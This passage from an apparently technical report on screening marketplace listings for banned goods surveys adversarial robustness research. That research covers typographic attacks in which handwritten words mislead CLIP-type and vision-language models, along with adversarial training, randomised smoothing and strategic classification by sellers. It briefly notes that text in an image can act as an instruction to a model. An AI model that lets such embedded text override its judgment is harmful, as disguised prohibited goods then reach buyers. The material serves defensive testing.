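| Image had missing or altered information | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| Part of the image was covered or distorted | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Overlooked key information in the image | 4 | 0 | 3 |
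| Saw something that wasn't there | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In 79 of its 100 errors, GPT-4o detected the relevant content but failed to find or correctly interpret the right rule. Only four errors came from covered or distorted images. A model that applies the wrong rule can still flag a prohibited listing, but it may give the seller the wrong reason.

The small share of errors from distorted images may not carry over to weapons. The violation in these adverts is usually a misleading claim, often in text, and the hard part is deciding what the claim implies. A rifle photo needs less interpretation, so blurring or covering might cause a larger share of the errors.

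Fine-tuning helped considerably, improving accuracy with both sets of rules. The researchers trained Qwen models on 80% of the images, about 11,000, and tested them on the rest. The fine-tuned version of the small Qwen model repeated 17 of the original's 100 errors. That count overstates the benefit if fine-tuning also caused new errors, or if some of the 100 images were in the training set. Fine-tuning also loses part of the advantage of a written rule, because the marketplace again needs thousands of labelled images.

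For texts, looking up the most similar labelled example and adding it to the prompt also improved accuracy. A marketplace can add new examples without retraining the model.

They also split the work between two models, so that one described the image and the other judged the description without seeing the image. Partial accuracy rose from 59.6% with GPT-4o alone to 61.7% when GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4o's descriptions, and from 59.1% with Claude 3.7 alone to 62.6% when GPT-4.1 judged Claude 3.7's. These gains are small, and some or all of them may come from GPT-4.1 being a better judge, since the researchers did not report a test in which GPT-4o judged its own descriptions. Two other judges slightly lowered full accuracy on GPT-4o's descriptions. The method also requires two model runs per image, though a platform can store the description and reuse it for other checks, as *UNIVID* does.

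### Results on newer models

The models in *EVADE-Bench* date from 2024 and 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Xie and colleagues report results for 2026 models on three tests closer to ordinary marketplace screening. The tests have 6,443 items in total and cover illegal goods, goods with sales restrictions, and photos that don't match the listing's title. The table compares three WeChat models, answering without written-out reasoning, with five larger open models. Scores are out of 100.

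| Test | WeChat 0.8B | WeChat 9B | WeChat 35B | Five larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal goods | 84.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 89.0–93.7 |
| Sales restrictions | 77.5 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 86.6–90.6 |
| Photo and title don't match | 38.5 | 85.6 | 87.4 | 84.0–91.7 |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The 9B model did nearly as well as models at least 20 times its size, so a marketplace may not need the largest model it can afford.

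The 0.8B model is reasonably good at recognising illegal goods but very poor at detecting mismatches between a photo and its title. Writing out its reasoning first doubles its mismatch score to 77.2 but hardly changes its score on illegal goods. Reasoning makes each check slower, so it would make sense to use it only for the checks it improves. For the 9B model, reasoning makes almost no difference on any of the three tests.

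These scores are much higher than those on *EVADE-Bench*, but the gap doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026. The products, rules and scoring differ, and the WeChat tests don't specifically select listings that sellers have disguised. WeChat's developers also built the tests from the company's own data, which may favor their models.

Even when a model scores in the nineties, most of its flags could be wrong on a live site, where prohibited listings are rare. A marketplace would need to measure the false positive rate before letting the model remove listings automatically.

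### When words in a photo override the object

Text in a picture can cause a model to misidentify what the picture shows. Researchers call deliberately adding such text a typographic attack. Unlike computed pixel changes, this attack requires no knowledge of the model's weights, and anyone can see the text.

The problem became well known through CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, and it turns both into embeddings that can be compared directly. It classifies a photo by choosing the label whose embedding is closest to the photo's, so it doesn't need training on labelled examples of each class. Many vision-language models that answer in text use an image encoder from CLIP or a similar system.

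CLIP also learned to recognize written words during training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual units inside the network and found some that responded to both a thing and its written name. One unit responded to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and when the researchers added dollar signs to a photo of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. When they wrote "iPod" over a photo of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

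*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a much larger scale. Nine people took 1,162 phone photos of everyday objects, each beside a note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a clean copy of each photo by covering the word with the colour of the note, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions comes from the word.

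Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. For a clock beside a note that read "taxi", the choices were "clock" and "taxi". Across 99 CLIP-type models, the word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table shows results for some of the models that answer in text.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
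| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

The visible word reduced Gemma 3 12B to little better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Larger models in the same family generally did better, but size alone doesn't explain the results. The accuracy of the 90B Llama 3.2 Vision dropped by 28 points, twice as much as that of the 34B LLaVA model.

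Westerhoff and colleagues trace much of the weakness to the image encoder. One CLIP-type design scored from 68% to 92% on the photos with visible words, depending on its training data. However, replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had been less affected by these words brought no clear improvement, so a marketplace can't assume that a stronger encoder will fix the whole system.

The test may exaggerate the risk for marketplaces. Models had to choose between two answers, one of which was the misleading word, whereas a screening prompt would normally contain the marketplace's own labels. Neither answer fully described a clock beside a note with "taxi" written on it, and a model that could answer freely might have mentioned both. The photos also showed ordinary objects and English words, so the drops don't show how many banned goods a screener would miss. The models in the table are from 2024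 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Researchers are still proposing defences, including *QuISE* (2026) and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026).

Covering all text before screening would prevent the confusion, but it would also remove useful evidence such as brand names and contact details. A marketplace could run the model on the photo with and without its text and send the listing to a reviewer if the answers differ. This would double the number of model runs, so it is more practical for categories where a miss does serious harm. An ordinary weapon classifier is another useful check because its training is unlikely to teach it what words mean. Text in an image can also be an instruction to the model, so developers should design the screener to treat everything in a listing as evidence and never as a command.

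Marketplaces can test for typographic confusion without collecting handwritten notes. Westerhoff and colleagues also used software to add the same words to the clean photos. Among the models that answer in text, the digital and handwritten words had the same effect on an average of about 81% of photos. A marketplace could therefore add words to photos of prohibited items it has already removed, run them through its screener and measure how far recall falls.

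## Training for resistance and its cost in accuracy

If tests show that a classifier's recall falls sharply on altered photos, the marketplace can train it on such photos. Augmentation is a weak form of this, because the software doesn't check whether a change misleads the model. In adversarial training, the software searches for the change that misleads the current model most, then trains the model to label the altered photo correctly. Models trained this way are harder to mislead but usually make more mistakes on ordinary photos. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable.

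### Training on the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a min-max problem. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss small. Adversarial training makes the average of the worst losses small:

min over θ of average [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

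Here L is the loss, x is a training photo, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the photo, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that shift each pixel value by at most ε.

To approximate the maximum, which represents the attacker, software starts from a small random change to the photo, uses the model's gradient to move the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the allowed range, and repeats. The engineer then works on the minimum with an ordinary training update on the altered photo and its original label, which trains the model to classify a disguised rifle as a rifle. The search has to start again at every update, because a change that misled the previous version of the model may not mislead the new one. If each search takes ten steps, an update needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one, and training takes roughly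 eleven times as much computing.

Adversarial training only works if the search finds image changes close to the most damaging ones possible. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches won't find much worse changes, though it doesn't rule out a rare one that they all miss.

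Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, had a robust accuracy of 46%. Its accuracy was 64% against changes computed without direct access to the network, a situation closer to a seller's. They also found that resistant networks have to be considerably larger than networks that only classify unaltered images well.

### Setting the balance between accuracy and stability

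Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave engineers a direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Their method, TRADES, starts by splitting the errors that an attacker can cause:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of photos that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the boundary between classes. For example, a model with a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 40% has a clean error of 5%, a boundary error of 55% and a robust error of 60%.

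TRADES has a separate penalty for each part:

loss = clean loss + β × (largest disagreement between the predictions for x and x + δ)

A larger weight β puts more emphasis on stability. (Zhang and colleagues instead use a parameter λ, which has the opposite effect.) *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) measures the disagreement with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

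For example, a model might give a rifle photo a 95% probability of showing a rifle, and its worst altered version 60%. The clean loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and the disagreement is about 0.56. Even with β = 1, the stability term makes up more than nine-tenths of the loss, so training mostly narrows the gap between the two predictions.

The stability term doesn't depend on the correct label, so giving it too much weight can produce a useless model. Zhang and colleagues show this with points on a line, where the correct class alternates between short segments of length ε. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can always move a point into the next segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same answer has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. As the stability weight grows, TRADES moves towards this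 constant answer.

The same problem is worse on a marketplace, where prohibited items are rare. A classifier that never flags anything is right about almost every listing, and sellers cannot change its output by altering their images. Engineers therefore need to train on a more balanced set and judge the classifier by its recall.

A penalty that needs no labels makes unlabelled photos useful for training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes a version of TRADES that uses a standard model's predictions in place of human labels on extra images. Marketplaces have very large numbers of unlabelled photos, but any prohibited item that the standard model missed would enter the training set labelled as permitted, and the resistant model would learn to miss it too.

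### A guarantee from random noise

Neither method guarantees that a better search won't find a change that defeats the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a different method, randomised smoothing. Software makes many copies of a photo, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change has little effect on the result, because the original and altered photos produce largely the same range of noisy copies.

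The label stays the same for any change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

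R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 values in a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels by a single step of 1/255, the length of the change is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. The guarantee in the example doesn't cover a change that large. It would if p_A were about 0.999, but the noise has a standard deviation (σ = 0.5) of half the range from black to white, and few classifiers would be that reliable on such noisy photos.

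Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the photos harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of ImageNet test photos would be labelled correctly under any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5. At the time, no other method with a guarantee had worked on ImageNet.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing, because the software has to classify many copies of each photo to estimate p_A. If it labels all of 100 copies "rifle", the estimate shows with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least about 0.93, which limits R to 0.75 when σ is 0.5. Those 100 runs would guarantee only that changes too small to see can't alter the photo's label.

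The guarantee also covers only the stability of the label, so if the smoothed classifier labels a rifle photo "permitted", that mistake can be as stable as a correct answer. The shape of the protected region is another limit. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), ordinary Gaussian noise protects equally in all directions, and researchers have developed other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

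### An example where the cost is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which no training method can achieve both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

Each item belongs to one of two equally common classes. It has one strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, that points to the correct class with probability p. It also has d weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η for one class and on −η for the other.

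With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature points to the correct class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time, because their errors mostly cancel. A classifier trained for the highest clean accuracy will therefore use the weak features. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the centre of each bell curve from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

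In a rifle photo, the strong feature might be the gun's shape, while the weak ones might be thousands of faint patterns in the lighting, background or compression that are slightly more common in prohibited listings.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of 1 − δ, and the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

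An example with 10,000 items shows where the limit comes from. The strong feature is right for 9,500 items and misleading for 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right. It therefore has to follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the strong one.

The attacker now shifts the weak features of all 10,000 items. The 9,500 items with a correct strong feature then look exactly like items whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier follows the weak features for at least 80% of them, so it gets at most 1,900 right. For the other 500, the strong and weak features now agree on the wrong class. If the classifier has used up its 100 permitted errors on disagreements, it always follows features that agree, so it gets all 500 wrong. That leaves 1,900 correct answers out of 10,000.

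Giving up a little clean accuracy raises the limit quickly. The limit is 38% when clean accuracy is 98%, 76% when it is 96%, and 95% when it is 95%. A classifier reaches 95% on both by not using the weak features. More training data can't remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the features, not a shortage of examples.

In the paper's experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it with larger training sets. A marketplace with only a few photos of a newly banned item might therefore lose less accuracy than the theorem suggests, or even gain some, although the benefit was smaller on photos of objects.

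### The case that better training could avoid it

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the trade-off comes from current training methods. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values.

| Images | Usual limit on changes (ε) | Smallest distance between classes |
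|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Selected ImageNet classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distances are between training images, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images that the researchers set aside in the last two collections. Every distance in the table is more than twice ε, so no allowed change can move a photo even halfway to another class.

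They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can change a photo by at most r. The classifier labels each photo with the nearest class. An unaltered rifle photo is at distance zero from the rifle class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change of less than r, it is still less than r from the rifle class and more than r from the others, so the label stays correct.

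This classifier is a proof of existence, but an engineer couldn't build it, because it requires knowing every photo that could belong to each class. A measured distance of 0.212 means only that some pixel value differs by 54 of the 255 steps. Two photos of the same rifle from different angles would easily differ by that much, so classes can be well separated by this measure and still be hard to learn.

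Yang and colleagues compared several training methods, including TRADES, to find out why real networks fall short. The methods that produced the most robust networks also left large gaps between accuracy on training images and on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and improved both clean and robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the shortfall to poor generalisation, and stresses that the amount of training data is important.

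*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises another objection, that the theorem's altered items aren't proper adversarial examples. In the numerical example above, an item with 10,000 shifted features looks more like a typical member of the other class, so someone who knew only these features would be right to change the label. A disguised rifle is different because buyers can still recognise it.

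The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues accept that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for a real set of photos, but argue that today's most accurate models may still depend on faint patterns and lose accuracy when training stops them from doing so. Yang and colleagues agree that current methods reduce accuracy. Their explanation for the loss seems better for ordinary objects such as guns, which people can recognize by sight, and it implies that the loss should shrink as methods improve.

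Some bans may be exceptions. The cross-hatching that helps distinguish ivory from bone is fine and can be faint. If it differs from the surrounding material by only a few brightness steps in a photo, an allowed change could erase it, and a model trained to ignore such changes would have to ignore the hatching too. A seller of a permitted replica and a seller of a real assault rifle might also use the same stock photo, in which case no image classifier can get both listings right, even without an attacker.

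### What resistant models achieve

RobustBench, a public ranking of resistant image classifiers, measures the accuracy lost to training for resistance on common test sets. It tests classifiers with AutoAttack, which the *RobustBench* paper describes as a combination of attacks with and without access to the model. RobustBench lowers a classifier's result if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows results from its CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026, for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value.

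| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Highest-ranked model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Combination of networks | 95.2% | 68.1% |

The highest-ranked model beats TRADES by about 9 points of clean accuracy and 21 points of robust accuracy. This strongly supports the view that much of the early loss of accuracy came from the training methods. The improvement also took 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself supplies 50,000 for training. Walmart's few thousand labelled photos would be a much weaker starting point.

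The combination in the last row, from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), mixes the predictions of an accurate network and a resistant one. A resistant network's probabilities change little when a photo is altered slightly, so when it is confident, an attacker has trouble overturning the combined answer. The combination's clean accuracy is slightly higher than the standard model's in the table, but the standard model is a single, smaller network, so the comparison doesn't prove that the resistance involved no loss of accuracy.

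Network size also affects resistance. RobustBench lists results for one method applied to three networks of different sizes, with the same number of synthetic images. The smallest had a clean accuracy of 87.4% and a robust accuracy of 58.5%, while the largest had 88.7% and 66.1%. A marketplace that uses small classifiers for speed, as Zhuanzhuan does, should therefore expect less resistance than the top-ranked networks achieve.

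Results are worse on collections with more classes. RobustBench lists the leading model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a clean accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%. For ImageNet, which has larger photos and 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 62.1% against changes of up to 4/255.

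Bunzel compared all 186 resistant models then on RobustBench with models that had standard training. On ImageNet, the resistant models' clean accuracy averaged 8.5 points below standard models with the same network design, and 17.9 points below the best standard model. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to resistance training, because the larger one also reflects differences in design and training data. Even the smaller figure may be too low, because Bunzel used the older published versions of some standard models as the baseline, although newer training recipes have improved them.

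The accuracy gap between resistant and standard models on ImageNet has narrowed over time. Resistant models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best standard model of that year. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, and the gap was less than 14 points. The comparison includes no models newer than 2024, so the current gap may be smaller. It probably hasn't disappeared, since *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss of clean accuracy from its own method and calls this common in adversarial training.

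Robust accuracy figures often fall after publication. Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% for TRADES, 4 points above its RobustBench figure. Four other defences in the CIFAR-10 ranking have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies below 2%. If a supplier promises resistance without losing accuracy, a marketplace should ask who has tried to break the model and how.

A proof of robustness avoids this uncertainty but sacrifices much more accuracy. One model on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.2%, so no future attack within the limit can push it lower, but its clean accuracy is only 44.7%.

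A marketplace cannot use these figures to estimate how much recall it would lose on assault rifles, because they average over all classes. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes evidence that adversarial training can affect some classes much more than others. A model might lose 2 points on average and 15 on assault rifles. ImageNet accuracy also counts errors that are irrelevant to a weapon detector, such as confusing two breeds of dog. However, assault rifles and hunting rifles look similar, so a model may lose more accuracy in separating them than it would on classes that look very different.

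### Whether resistance carries over to visible changes

The evidence on sellers and similar advertisers points mostly to visible alterations, such as covering part of a photo. These are much larger than the changes of a few brightness steps that the figures above concern. If a seller covers a 50-by-50-pixel square, about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel photo, and this changes each value in the square by half the brightness range, each value moves about 32 times as far as the ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows. In straight-line distance, the whole change is about 68 times the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example.

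A model can resist a change that its training didn't include. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained models against small shifts in every pixel value and tested them on two other sets of changes. One set limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the other limits the sum of the individual changes. Both allow large changes to a few pixels, so they are slightly more like a mark on the photo. Resistance carried over to these changes better after the researchers modified the first layers of the network.

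This shows that the network's design affects how well resistance carries over. It is weak evidence about covered or cropped photos, because these sets still allow only a small total change. RobustBench also ranks resistance to common corruptions of image quality separately, so a good result against computed changes doesn't count as evidence of resistance to these corruptions.

Resistance training might offer more than this if resistant models use the same features as people. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels with the most influence on their resistant models lined up better with what people see in an image. If a model recognised a rifle by the parts that buyers look for, a seller would find it harder to hide the rifle from the model without also hiding it from buyers. But the title of a later paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), disputes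 that resistant models in general categorise images as people do, and a marketplace shouldn't assume that its resistant model relies on the same features as a buyer.

Training on the changes that sellers use would be more direct. The min-max formula works with any set S of changes that software can search. For covering, the software could place a patch at 20 positions on each training photo and train on the version with the highest loss. Blur, rotation and cropping would work similarly, with the strength limited so that a person can still recognise the item. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set depends on the application, and a marketplace can choose it from altered listings that its moderators have removed. The model may still fail on disguises outside the set.

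### When a resistant model catches more

A marketplace has to decide whether catching more altered prohibited listings is worth missing more unaltered ones. In a hypothetical example, a standard model catches 90% of unaltered prohibited listings and 20% of altered ones, while a resistant model catches 80% of the unaltered listings and 60% of the altered ones.

This comparison is fair only if the two models have the same false positive rate. Lowering a model's threshold raises its recall on every kind of prohibited listing, so a model can appear resistant merely because it flags more listings overall. To match the rates, the marketplace can run both models on the same sample of permitted listings and set each threshold so that the model wrongly flags, say, 1% of them.

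If a is the share of prohibited listings that sellers have altered, the models' overall recall is

standard: 0.9 × (1 − a) + 0.2 × a = 0.9 − 0.7a

resistant: 0.8 × (1 − a) + 0.6 × a = 0.8 − 0.2a

The two models catch the same share of prohibited listings when 0.1 = 0.5a, or a = 0.2, where a is the fraction of those listings that sellers have altered. Above that fraction, the resistant model catches more.

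| Share altered | Caught per 1,000 by standard model | Caught per 1,000 by resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 800 |
| 5% | 865 | 790 |
| 20% | 760 | 760 |
| 50% | 550 | 700 |

In general, the break-even share is

recall lost on plain listings / (recall lost on plain listings + recall gained on altered listings)

In this example, the break-even share is 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. If better training cut the loss on plain listings to 2 points, the resistant model would be ahead once sellers altered about 5% of prohibited listings. If the loss stayed at 10 points but the model's resistance carried over poorly, so that it caught only 30% of altered listings, the break-even share would rise to 50%.

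These calculations give every miss the same weight. If a marketplace considers a deliberate seller's listing three times as harmful as an unintentional violation, the 40-point gain on altered listings counts as 120, and the break-even share in the original example falls to 10 / 130, or about 8%.

A platform can estimate its classifier's false positive rate from permitted listings, and its recall on unaltered photos from a labelled test set. It rarely knows the recall on the altered listings that sellers post, because it doesn't see most of the ones it misses. It can estimate this recall by altering its own photos of removed items, but the estimate is useful only if sellers make similar changes.

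A marketplace rarely knows what share of prohibited listings sellers have altered, and its removal records understate that share. Suppose sellers have altered 20% of prohibited listings and the marketplace uses the standard model. Of every 1,000 prohibited listings, the model catches 720 of the 800 plain ones and 40 of the 200 altered ones, so only about 5% of removals are altered listings. If sellers have altered half of all prohibited listings, the share among removals is still only 18%. A marketplace that compared this figure with the 20% break-even point would keep the standard model, although the resistant model would catch 150 more of every 1,000 prohibited listings.

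## When sellers adjust to the threshold

A marketplace choosing between two models needs to know how many prohibited listings sellers have altered, but that number depends partly on the threshold it sets. If it tightens the threshold, more sellers have a reason to change their photos. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better decision. It treats screening as a game in which the platform sets a rule and sellers then decide whether changing a listing is worth the trouble.

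### What passing is worth to a seller

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) described an early version of this game for spam filters. In the paper's model, a spammer alters a message only if getting it through is worth more than the changes cost. The cost includes lost sales, since a message altered too heavily no longer helps sell the product.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the model that most later research builds on. In marketplace terms, x is the seller's original listing and f is the platform's rule, which gives 1 to a listing that passes and −1 to one that it flags. The seller can submit a different version, y, at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses the version with the highest value of

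f(y) − c(x, y)

Changing a flagged listing so that it passes raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. The seller therefore changes the listing only if some such change costs less than 2.

The platform aims to maximize the share of its decisions that are correct for the listings as they were before sellers altered them. A disguised rifle that passes counts as an error, however harmless the new photo looks. Because the platform sets its rule before sellers respond, it should judge each possible rule by its accuracy after they respond, not by its accuracy on today's listings.

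### Moving the threshold

Suppose a marketplace flags listings that score 0.7 or more for "assault rifle", and sellers find it worthwhile to lower a score by up to 0.2. A prohibited listing with a true score of 0.85 can drop to 0.69 and pass, but one at 0.95 can only drop to 0.75 and is still flagged. Every prohibited listing with a true score from 0.7 to just under 0.9 passes.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches these listings again, because a seller who starts at 0.7 or above can't get below 0.5. But it also flags permitted listings that score between 0.5 and 0.7, unless honest sellers change their photos too. The size of this problem depends on how many listings score in that range. The example below uses an invented set of 10,000 listings.

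| True score | Prohibited | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 40 | 10 |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 20 | 400 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 9,400 |

The results then depend on who responds.

| Threshold | Who changes photos | Prohibited listings caught | Permitted listings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Nobody | 70 | 100 |
| 0.7 | Only sellers of prohibited items | 40 | 100 |
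| 0.5 | Only sellers of prohibited items | 70 | 500 |
| 0.5 | Every seller who gains by it | 70 | 100 |

The first and last rows have the same results. The stricter threshold exactly cancels the effect of the altered photos, but only because 400 honest sellers have changed their photos too. If honest sellers don't change their photos, precision falls from 41% to 12%.

Of the two founding papers, the one by Dalvi and colleagues assumes that only the spammer adapts, while the one by Hardt and colleagues assumes that everyone does. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth on a marketplace, since an honest seller may not realize that a photo of a hunting rifle looks suspicious.

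Hardt and colleagues also give an algorithm for choosing the threshold. It takes labelled examples, computes which would pass each candidate threshold after their owners responded to it, and picks the threshold with the fewest errors. The algorithm is efficient when the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new version and a value for the old one. In their example, a family buys books because a school favours children from homes with many books, and going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50.

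Evasion is more complicated when a seller can pick the cheapest of several disguises. The algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of disguises. For arbitrary costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to exist. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple class of rules that becomes impossible to learn reliably from examples once people respond to the rule. A marketplace can still adjust a single threshold, but these results mean that no general method exists for training a whole classifier against sellers' responses.

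### The burden on honest sellers

The 400 honest sellers in the example get the right decision, so accuracy doesn't reflect their trouble. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring it as a rule's social burden, which is the average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the lowest cost at which that person could pass. Someone who would pass anyway has a burden of zero.

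The next table applies this idea to the invented listings. It assumes that every seller who gains by changing a photo does so, and that scores are evenly spread within each band. The last column shows the total amount by which honest sellers would have to lower their scores for all permitted listings to pass.

| Threshold | Prohibited listings caught | Permitted listings flagged | Honest sellers who change photos | Total reduction needed |
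|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 11.5 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 55 | 245 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 100 | 400 | 71.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 30 more prohibited listings and makes the burden about six times as large. Milli and colleagues proved that a stricter threshold never lowers the burden. They also proved that any rule more accurate under gaming than the ordinary best rule imposes a higher burden.

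Earlier research has been criticised for considering only two extremes, ignoring gaming or maximising accuracy whatever the burden on honest sellers. A marketplace could reasonably settle on a threshold of 0.6. The cost rule for thresholds counts only misses and wrongful removals, so it would need another term for honest sellers' effort. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) includes such a term in training, which lets the developer control the balance between accuracy and that effort.

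The burden also falls unevenly. Using American credit-score data, Milli and colleagues show that a lender who becomes more accurate in this way can widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk for groups with high effort costs. On a marketplace, a shop with a studio can retake a photo in minutes, while someone selling a late relative's hunting rifle may have only one picture and not know what is wrong with it.

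These proofs assume that the same improvement is equally burdensome for any two people who look equally likely to deserve a pass. That assumption fits marketplaces badly, because an honest seller can take a clearer photo without losing customers, whereas a seller who hides part of a rifle loses some. If changes are half as burdensome for honest sellers, it is worth their while to lower a score by up to 0.4. The threshold of 0.5 would then catch the same 70 prohibited listings and flag only 10 permitted ones, compared with 500 when honest sellers do nothing. This improvement depends on whether honest sellers know what to change.

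### Unknown costs and real improvements

The example also assumes that the marketplace knows how far sellers will go. A seller may disguise an expensive rifle more heavily than a cheap replica, and a seller willing to lower a score by 0.3 can get a listing at 0.75 past the threshold of 0.5. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops this assumption. In its model, the platform knows neither people's true features nor how far they will go to alter them, which can differ from person to person, so it has to learn from what they submit.

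A marketplace could estimate how much sellers typically lower a photo's score by comparing the scores of altered photos with those of earlier versions from the same sellers. The estimate would probably be too low, because sellers who achieve the largest reductions are the most likely to escape notice.

A rough estimate of sellers' costs may still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They based the cost of each change to a review on the revenue a spammer would lose, so removing a web address had a high cost and adding words a low one. When they deliberately gave the algorithm inaccurate costs, it still beat a standard classifier, even when spammers made only small changes. However, the researchers calculated the spammers' responses instead of observing them, and the "true" costs were a variation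 on their own guess. The test shows that the method tolerates some error in the costs, but not that real spammers behave this way.

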